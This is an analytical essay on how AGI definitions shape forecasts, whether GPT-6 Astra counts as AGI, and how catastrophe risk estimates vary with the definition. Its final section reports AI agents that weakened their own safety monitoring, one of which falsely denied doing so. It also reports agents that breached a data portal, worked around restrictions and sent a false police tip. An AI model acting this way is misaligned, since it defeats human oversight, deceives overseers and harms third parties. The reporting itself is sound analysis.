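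The superforecasters put the probability by 2070 at over 50 percent for the listed tests, 13 percent for AI that can replace human labor, and under 4 percent for explosive growth. A newspaper could have reported any of these figures as the chance of "AGI by 2070". The experts' estimates for the same three outcomes were over 50, 25 and 16 percent.

The superforecasters also gave a higher probability to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists than to AGI existing by 2070. This would be inconsistent if the superforecasters expected him to use the survey's definition, but they may have expected him to accept a weaker one that doesn't require machines to be able to replace all human workers.

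These comparisons are limited because only about 30 superforecasters answered the questions on Bostrom and the listed tests, while 78 completed the survey. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and many people answered it after the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022. The release should have raised their probabilities for AGI, so it can't explain why the later figures were lower. Most of the spread probably reflects the definitions, since the questions were only a few months apart and drew on largely the same pool of people.

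### Tests, judges and announcements

The method used to settle a forecast determines what the forecast is about. The tournament's questions about listed tests and about Bostrom show two methods, and a third is to wait for a company to announce that it has built AGI.

Listed tests let anyone check the result and make it difficult to change the definition after the fact. But the author has to guess years ahead which tests will matter. The Metaculus question from 2020, for example, stayed open because of its video game test while people argued over whether AI had already reached far more demanding goals.

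A judge can ignore a test that has turned out to be irrelevant. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the technology. A straight line drawn between the figures for 2050 and 2100 puts even odds of Bostrom affirming AGI at about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts. Those dates are 17 and 10 years after their medians for the listed tests, so both groups expected this judge to be harder to satisfy than the tests. (The true curves are unlikely to be straight, so the dates are approximate.)

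People also have to trust the judge. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 was to resolve on whether "industry experts" agreed it had arrived. One trader considered such experts biased and refused to bet. Naming a judge in advance, as the tournament did, at least prevents anyone from picking experts because of their answers.

An announcement is usually the easiest event to verify, but it provides the least information about AI. The prediction market Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules, which contain no definition of AGI. The outcome therefore depends on whether OpenAI calls a model AGI, regardless of whether that model has no new abilities or runs the whole economy. Traders gave an announcement a 12 percent chance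 on 3 June 2026. Later that month, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that somebody would have weakly general AI by 11 November.

The rules accept a statement from OpenAI or from "an official representative of the company", but don't specify how definite the statement must be or whether an offhand remark counts. They make official information the primary source but also allow a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket gave the rules a C for clarity, partly because they include no way to resolve a conflict between the two sources.

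On 6 September 2026, around the time of Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", which Forrester describes as a reference to Astra. Huang gave no definition, and his post couldn't settle the contract because he doesn't represent OpenAI. OpenAI's president, who does, also made remarks about AGI that month. In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" but did not claim to have created AGI. Traders could agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about what counts as an announcement, with those who bet "yes" citing the president's remarks and those who bet "no" citing the launch post.

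Companies may also have commercial reasons to hurry or delay announcing AGI. An earlier Metaculus question, on whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, resolved as "no". This result reflects how OpenAI chose to describe the model and doesn't establish which definitions of AGI it met.

The Metaculus question on general AI combines these methods and can resolve in any of three ways: a direct demonstration that a system meets all the criteria, a confident and credible statement by its developers that it could meet them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. This is a sensible compromise, because the developers must make a checkable claim about the listed tests, and the vote can settle borderline cases. The rules also allow tests that are "sufficiently similar" to the Turing test and the model car, so the question need not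 stay open just because no one has run those exact tests.

The most interesting questions remain difficult under any method. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, lists some that markets would ideally answer, including whether enlarging current AI systems will be enough to reach AGI and whether AI will have the wrong goals. It observes that such questions tend to be far off, conditional on something else or hard to resolve. A platform can replace one of them with a question that is easier to check, but its users then need to remember the substitution.

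### What remains when the definition is fixed

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain some but not all of the disagreement about AGI dates. Part of the apparent disagreement arises because people are forecasting different stages. A computer scientist might predict when the first capable system will exist inside the company that built it, while an economist might predict when such systems will visibly change employment. "AGI by 2030" and "no major effect on jobs until 2045" could both be right.

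But they also find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the same target. For example, they cite the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of November 2025, which included a question about something far more definite than AGI. It asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. (In November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.) A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 percent chance and another quarter gave 30 percent or less, a difference that disputes over the word "AGI" can't explain.

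The panel agreed more on how significant AI would be by 2040, though the question was vaguer. The median expert expected it to be comparable to a "technology of the century", which could describe either a useful tool or a machine that replaces most workers.

The gap between forecasts of AI risk also depends on the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a long discussion between people who were worried about AI and sceptics. The two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe, and neither moved much towards the other. On a question about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, the median forecasts were 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The broader outcome and longer deadline halved the gap, but the groups still disagreed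 on the original question.

A group's forecast can change considerably even when the definition stays the same. The AI Futures Project, which builds models of AI progress, forecasts several milestones separately, including an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The definition of success had not changed, but the revision was about as large as the gap between the two Metaculus questions.

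The tournament allows a rough comparison of how much forecasts varied with the definition and with the group of forecasters. The experts' probability of transformative AI by 2070 was about four times the superforecasters', and their probability of AGI was about twice as high. For the listed tests, the groups' median dates were 14 years apart. Both groups had the same definitions, so these gaps reflect disagreements about the world. Changing the definition made a larger difference. The superforecasters' probability for 2070 was more than thirteen times as high for the listed tests as for transformative AI. When two dates for AGI conflict, it therefore makes sense to ask about the definitions first, though the answer probably won't fully resolve the conflict.

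## Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people who had seen the same test scores disagreed about whether it was AGI. Some may have been wrong about what Astra can do, while others may have disagreed only about what to call it.

### Earlier announcements

In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft wrote that they saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did, but not about whether it amounted to general intelligence. The economist Tyler Cowen called OpenAI's o3 AGI when it came out in April 2025, and asked doubters how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already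 had human-level intelligence. They argued that it is unfair to demand that a machine be good at everything, because no person is. They also denied that general intelligence requires a body or humanlike efficiency in learning. The last point conflicts with Chollet's definition, because he defines intelligence as efficient learning.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing for Astra on 3 September. He still thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a news report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was now a "mission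 concept or spiritual concept". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

His colleagues gave different answers. About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told TIME that the company had not quite reached AGI, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. At around the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said OpenAI was 80 percent of the way to AGI. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports both remarks in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), whose title asks why people still won't call such a strong model AGI.

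Three days after the launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting an earlier post that said 300,000, and that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, because Nvidia sells the chips, which is a good reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

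It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, and that time he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The March claim therefore ruled out little, but listeners could at least tell what it meant.

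### The test scores

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, responded by assessing Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. For some of the oldest proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Most of the newer results come from OpenAI.

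| Test | What it measures | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software tasks | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks | 41.4% |

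These percentages are not on a common scale. OpenAI compares Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench only with other models' scores, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with a person at such work. Astra scored highest of the models listed, and its predecessor scored 18.1 percent. But a system that fails more than half of a set of professional tasks doesn't clearly meet a definition of AGI based on doing most paid work.

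Astra was also not the best model on every general measure. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in the same week, scored 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and beat Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 on an index that combines many tests. If Astra counts as AGI because of its average ability, Fable should count too.

Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A more capable internal model wrote the proposed proof, and OpenAI used Astra to put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with everything that OpenAI's systems can do combined. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems", so a collection of models might qualify as AGI under its definition, whereas other definitions require a single system to have all the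 abilities.

### Two scores on one test

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test on which the best models had scored under 1 percent in May, did most to start the argument. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gives two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* because it ran Astra in two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its task).

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and it scored from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning it did. The other harness used OpenAI's own tools to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long sessions. Astra's best score rose to 99.9 percent with these tools, and the amount of reasoning mattered much less, since its score never fell below 96 percent.

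The second score seems unfair to Astra, because it was measured with Astra's train of thought taken away after every move, and people don't forget theirs. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, adds that people rely on notebooks, software and each other, and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

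An experiment from July shows how much a harness can contribute. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that made older models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 percent on the public games without this harness and 95 percent with it. The harness was tailored to this kind of problem, while OpenAI says that its own settings were not. Even so, a score on ARC-AGI-3 measures a model together with its harness, so someone who asks whether "Astra" is AGI has to decide whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness.

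ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With OpenAI's tools, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to go on separating people from machines, and it admits that this was wrong. (It counts efficiency in moves. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost almost $19,000.)

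ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and "any skill a human can" covers far more than games. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that models from Google and Anthropic had also scored above 97 percent by November, so a high score no longer distinguishes Astra from theirs.

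### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the model looked impressive, but he expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He proposed trying it on ten tasks from his December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage divide the tasks by the level of human ability they require.

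| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
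| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. A panel of judges will decide. They may count a task that nobody has attempted if AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's time. Ten separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

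Both men agreed that success would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it. Hardly any human could pass, a point one reader made at the time about the books, screenplays and discoveries. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have six successes and would still need two from the last row.

On the day Astra launched, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the passage. A few days later he reportedly credited Astra with one or two, though the source is an anonymous news summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. Astra's other results are most relevant to the video games and the proofs, but they don't settle either one, because ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most video games, and the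 rules require success on 20 proofs out of 20 from different areas of mathematics.

### The verdict under each definition

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Some of the verdicts below come from the people who wrote the definitions, and others follow from what the definitions require.

| Definition | Does Astra qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | Yes | They already counted the language models of 2023 |
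| Huang's definition of March 2026 | Yes, by his account | He said that AI had met it before Astra existed |
| Forrester's first stage of AGI | Yes, but only just | Forrester judges that Astra builds its own tools and learns within a session |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Yes at the lowest grade | ChatGPT was already "Emerging"; Astra's exact grade is unsettled |
| OpenAI's charter | Unsettled | Nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most paid work |
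| ARC Prize | Not shown | The games cover only a small part of what people can learn |
| The psychometric score | Probably not | It requires full marks, including for storing long-term memories |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Not shown | Marcus reportedly credits it with one or two, and it needs eight |
| HLMI | No | Astra can't do physical work such as plumbing |
| Transformative AI | Not so far | Society has not changed on the scale of the industrial revolution |

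OpenAI could have provided more evidence on whether Astra meets the company's own definition of AGI. Its GDPval test compares AI with professionals on tasks from many occupations, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. Reliability also matters for this definition, because few employers would accept a 50 percent success rate. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for 12 hours at that rate, but for only 70 minutes at an 80 percent success rate.

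Aguilera Briones found a similar split before Astra, using a framework called DAF-AGI that grades definitions by how well they could settle a public dispute. The criteria include whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, and which humans it uses for comparison. A separate audit records who wrote the definition and who would profit from a verdict.

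Aguilera Briones then applied six families of definitions to the claim, typical of 2023 to 2025, that current AI was AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

| Family | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | Could pass |
| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI had replaced labor |
| Levels of ability | "Emerging" only |
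| Psychometric tests | Did not pass |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Did not pass |
| The view that no single definition is possible | Refuses to give a verdict |

The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI could hold only under definitions that let the claimant choose the tasks. It is also easier to defend because the comparison with a "well-educated adult" is ambiguous. Beating such a person at many tasks is much easier than matching them at everything, as the psychometric definition requires.

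These results come from one person, who both wrote the claim and judged it, and no second assessor has checked the scores. The grades also depend on the assumption that a definition is meant to settle disputes. As Aguilera Briones acknowledges, someone who wanted an early warning might reasonably choose a definition that is easier to meet and accept some false alarms.

Some of the evidence is already out of date. The claim failed on learning efficiency partly because the best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition had scored only 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91 percent. ARC Prize did not change its verdict, because its definition requires much more than success on that test.

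### Is the dispute about words?

In his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes", the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to tell whether a dispute is only about the meaning of a word. The people who disagree stop using the word and try to restate their disagreement. If they can't find anything left to disagree about, the dispute was probably verbal. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He is north of it, then east, south and west, but he is never behind it. People who accept both facts can only disagree about what "go round" means.

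Here is what some people in the Astra dispute might say if they couldn't use the term "AGI". AI researcher Toby Walsh and AI evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson gave their views in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

| Person | The claim without "AGI" | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | People will look back on about now as a turning point in AI | Waiting some years |
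| Walsh | Astra fails at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do | Looking for examples |
| Marcus | Astra will struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world | Giving it such tasks |
| Knoop | Nobody has shown that Astra can invent new concepts and research programmes | Evidence of such inventions |
| Johnson | Measuring intelligence by paid work neglects care and ethical judgement | Facts alone would not |

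All five claims could be true. A model could mark a turning point in history while failing at things that are easy for a child, so Brockman doesn't need to deny that Astra has weaknesses. Walsh made a clear prediction when he said he would eat his hat if nobody found such failures, but finding them wouldn't prove Brockman wrong, so to that extent they are arguing about what "AGI" means.

People still disagree about what Astra can do, though. Somebody who thinks it can already replace most office workers will make different plans from somebody who expects it to fail outside tests. They would find out which of them is wrong sooner by asking whether Astra can do office work than by asking whether it is AGI.

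Huxiu suggests that the dispute shows that AGI has not arrived, because people would stop arguing if AI had crossed the threshold. This assumes that everyone has the same threshold in mind. If one person's threshold is a chatbot and another's is a machine that can do every job, they will keep disagreeing after AI has crossed the first.

Johnson doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument supports leaving the question open or asking a better one.

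### An essentially contested concept

Some disputes about words are hard to settle by choosing a definition. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People argue endlessly about whether a country is truly democratic, and each side has respectable arguments. The word expresses approval, and democracy has many parts, such as elections, equality and participation, which people rank differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie also required that the rival uses descend from an original example whose authority everybody accepts, and that competition between them help to sustain or develop what was good about that example.

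AGI meets several of these conditions. "Intelligence" is usually a compliment, and it has many parts, which people rank differently. OpenAI favours paid work in its charter, Chollet favours learning, and Johnson would include care. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets the condition about an exemplar. The human mind is an obvious candidate, but Gubrud, who first used the term, didn't require AGI to resemble the brain. Aguilera Briones thinks the partial fit is enough to predict that better evidence about AI won't by itself end the argument.

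Gallie's view and Chalmers's test are compatible. People who stop saying "AGI" can still disagree about which abilities are worth building or deserve to count as achievements. That disagreement is about values, so it isn't merely verbal, and Astra's score on another benchmark wouldn't resolve it. But it has little to do with when AI will be able to run a power station, so a forecaster can name that ability without settling the disagreement.

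The comparison with democracy is weaker in one respect. Campaigners who gave up the word "democracy" would lose the name of an ideal that they want governments to live up to, while a researcher who replaces "AGI" with "AI that can do any remote job" loses mostly prestige.

### Did anyone move the line?

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard after seeing the results. The written record supports this less often than one might expect.

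Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts from the psychometric definition to the ten tasks, but Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, before the psychometric definition and long before Astra. They took most of the tasks from proposals Marcus had made in 2023 and 2024, and the only later changes clarified the obituaries task and made the proofs task easier. It is still fair to ask why Marcus prefers the harder list.

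ARC Prize had also said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It replaces its tests as AI masters them, and Knoop says the next one will focus on invention, according to Bauschard. Changing the tests while keeping the definition fixed is consistent, but it leaves outsiders unable to say in advance what result would persuade ARC Prize that AGI had arrived.

Forrester published its own definition in August 2025, 13 months before applying it to Astra, so it didn't change its definition to fit the model either. But the definition isn't fully consistent. It describes AGI as software that pursues goals "across domains", while the first of its four stages requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could therefore reach the first stage without meeting the definition of AGI. Forrester's headline, that AGI has arrived, depends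 on the easier first-stage requirement.

Huang changed his grounds for claiming AGI. In March he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and in September to Astra, as TechSpot notes. If AGI existed in March, it could not have arrived in September. Brockman never set a threshold for AGI, so he can't have moved it. Bauschard, who settles on "proto-AGI" himself, observes that a claim about the start of an era is harder to refute than a claim that a system has passed a test. By Popper's standard, that makes it less informative.

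### When the label had consequences

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Huxiu reports that Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology in return. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, which the contract did not define. The idea was that AGI would be too important to belong to one company.

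| Date | What the agreement said about AGI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board can declare AGI, which ends Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 | Exclusive rights also end when a system can generate a certain profit, reportedly about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts has to confirm any declaration by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Fixed dates replace the trigger: Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and the sharing of revenue to 2030 |

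The first version let OpenAI's board decide, even though OpenAI could have gained by declaring AGI early and Microsoft would have had good reason to object. The profit test was much easier to check, but it measured commercial success instead of intelligence, so a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away would have failed it. The panel would have been more independent than OpenAI's board, but its members would still have had to decide what "AGI" meant.

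If the 2025 version of the contract had still been in force when Brockman spoke, his opinion could have started a legal dispute. Lawyers would have argued over whether 62.7 or 99.9 percent was the proper score, and it would not have helped the losing side to say that the question was only about the meaning of a word. By September 2026 a declaration had no effect on Microsoft's rights, so Brockman could welcome the AGI era without either company losing anything. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from this order of events, since companies have many reasons to rewrite a contract.

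The two companies had in effect applied Chalmers's method. They removed the disputed word and agreed in writing on how long each payment and permission would last.

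## Whether danger depends on which definition is met

A government deciding when to restrict AI can't replace "AGI" with fixed dates, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, because it doesn't know when the danger will come. It could use a definition of AGI as a warning sign, but only if catastrophe is much more likely once a system meets the definition than before.

### Estimates of catastrophe given AGI

*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), a forecasting question on Metaculus, had a forecast of 2 percent in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, the forecast was 1 percent, with 168 forecasters. The title doesn't define AGI. If forecasters applied the platform's four tests for general AI, they were estimating the danger from a system that can hold a conversation, pass exams, write programs and build a model car.

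Forecasters answering related questions didn't expect AGI to transform the economy quickly. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4 percent a year, and they gave only a one-in-four chance of more than 11.6 percent. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, "transformative AI" meant growth above 15 percent.

The forecasters were also more divided than the median suggests. When 70 people had answered the extinction question, in October 2024, Metaculus showed a median of 1 percent and a mean of 13.2 percent. Half of them had given 1 percent or less, so the other half must have averaged about 25 percent. Scoring doesn't help here, because if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to penalize the forecasters who had predicted survival.

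After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters and experts for the probability of human extinction by 2100, first assuming that AGI (in short, AI that can replace human labor) had arrived by 2070, and then assuming that transformative AI had. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 1 percent in both cases. The experts' median was 6 percent given AGI and 3 percent given transformative AI.

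The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios for 2030: a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

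Other survey estimates are not conditional on AGI. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Forecasters | Condition | Outcome | Median |
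|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | AGI, undefined in the title | Extinction within five years | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI can replace human labor by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI can replace human labor by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
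| Expert panel, 2026 | Slow progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Rapid progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | None | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The experts of 2022 look six times as worried as the Metaculus forecasters, but they were asked about a longer period. If AGI arrives by 2070, at least 30 years remain until 2100. A risk of 1 percent in each five-year period would add up over 30 years to:

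1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059

That is almost exactly the experts' 6 percent. The two groups could therefore agree about the yearly risk, although it needn't stay constant.

The estimates also cover different outcomes. During the tournament itself, experts gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Comparing the panel's 10 percent with Metaculus's 1 percent mixes these outcomes as well as two definitions of advanced AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the same problem with estimates of "doom", which can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment.

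The tournament's conditional question is also ambiguous, because it asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 1 percent with the 0.225 percent that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI, and concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the risk. But superforecasters in the tournament had also put the chance of extinction from *any* cause by 2100 at 1 percent. If they took the conditional question literally, then the assumption of AGI did not change their answer. They probably had extinction caused by AI in mind, but the wording does not confirm it.

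Some estimates depend on what governments do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports three estimates from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving put it at about 50 percent without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These numbers don't show whether the three disagree about AI, politics or neither.

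### How sharply the danger rises

A fairer comparison keeps the forecasters, the outcome and the period the same, and changes only whether AI has met the definition. If E is extinction and D is the event that AI meets the definition, then:

P(E, given not D) = (P(E) − P(D) × P(E, given D)) / (1 − P(D))

The tournament's participants supplied every number on the right side of the equation. Using the experts' estimates for AGI, the probability of extinction without AGI is (0.02 − 0.25 × 0.06) / 0.75, or about 0.7 percent. On these estimates, extinction is nine times as likely with AGI as without it.

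| Group and definition | Chance of D by 2070 | Extinction if D | Extinction if not D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 13% | 1% | 0.11% | 9 |
| Superforecasters, transformative AI | 3.8% | 1% | 0.19% | 5 |
| Experts, AGI | 25% | 6% | 0.7% | 9 |
| Experts, transformative AI | 16% | 3% | 1.8% | 1.7 |

On these figures, AI that can replace human labor is a better warning sign than explosive growth, even though explosive growth is less likely. A stricter definition of AGI therefore doesn't necessarily pick out more dangerous cases. Perhaps the experts thought that a year of record growth would also suggest that people were still running the economy.

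The ratios are rough because fewer than 25 experts answered, medians don't have to satisfy the formula, and the uncertainty about causes affects every row. If the superforecasters meant extinction from any cause, their ratio for AGI would be one instead of nine.

The 2026 panel avoids that last problem because its question specified that AI caused the catastrophe. The experts' median was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030 (1 percent versus 0.08 percent). This is the clearest sign that forecasters think the level of AI matters a great deal.

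However, this comparison doesn't locate a threshold, because the two scenarios are very far apart and the risk might rise steadily between them or jump at some point. The scenarios also differ in how fast AI improves. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and a definition that lists only abilities wouldn't account for speed. The 2 percent estimate for slow progress also isn't the risk of a world without AGI, because AI that was only an assistant in 2030 would have another 70 years to improve.

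Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is a reason to raise their probabilities for the arrival premise, but it provides little evidence about the hazard premise, on which nobody has a forecasting track record.

### Serious harm without AGI

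Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities "may precede AGI under any definition". A system that falls well short of general intelligence could still have dangerous abilities in hacking, biological research or persuasion. "Any" is slightly too strong, because AGI had already arrived by 2023 under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition. But the claim is plausible for every demanding definition, and the events of 2026 support it.

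In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. Earlier that year, Yoshua Bengio warned that AI's usefulness to hackers was growing far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block that use, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

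Other harm came from agents that nobody had told to do anything wrong. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One of these agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it.

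Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

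None of these systems could do every human job or keep itself running without people. A government whose rules covered only AGI in either of those senses would have had no rules to apply. A lower threshold of general ability might not have helped much, since the attackers often used cheap models and the police received their false tip from a small one.

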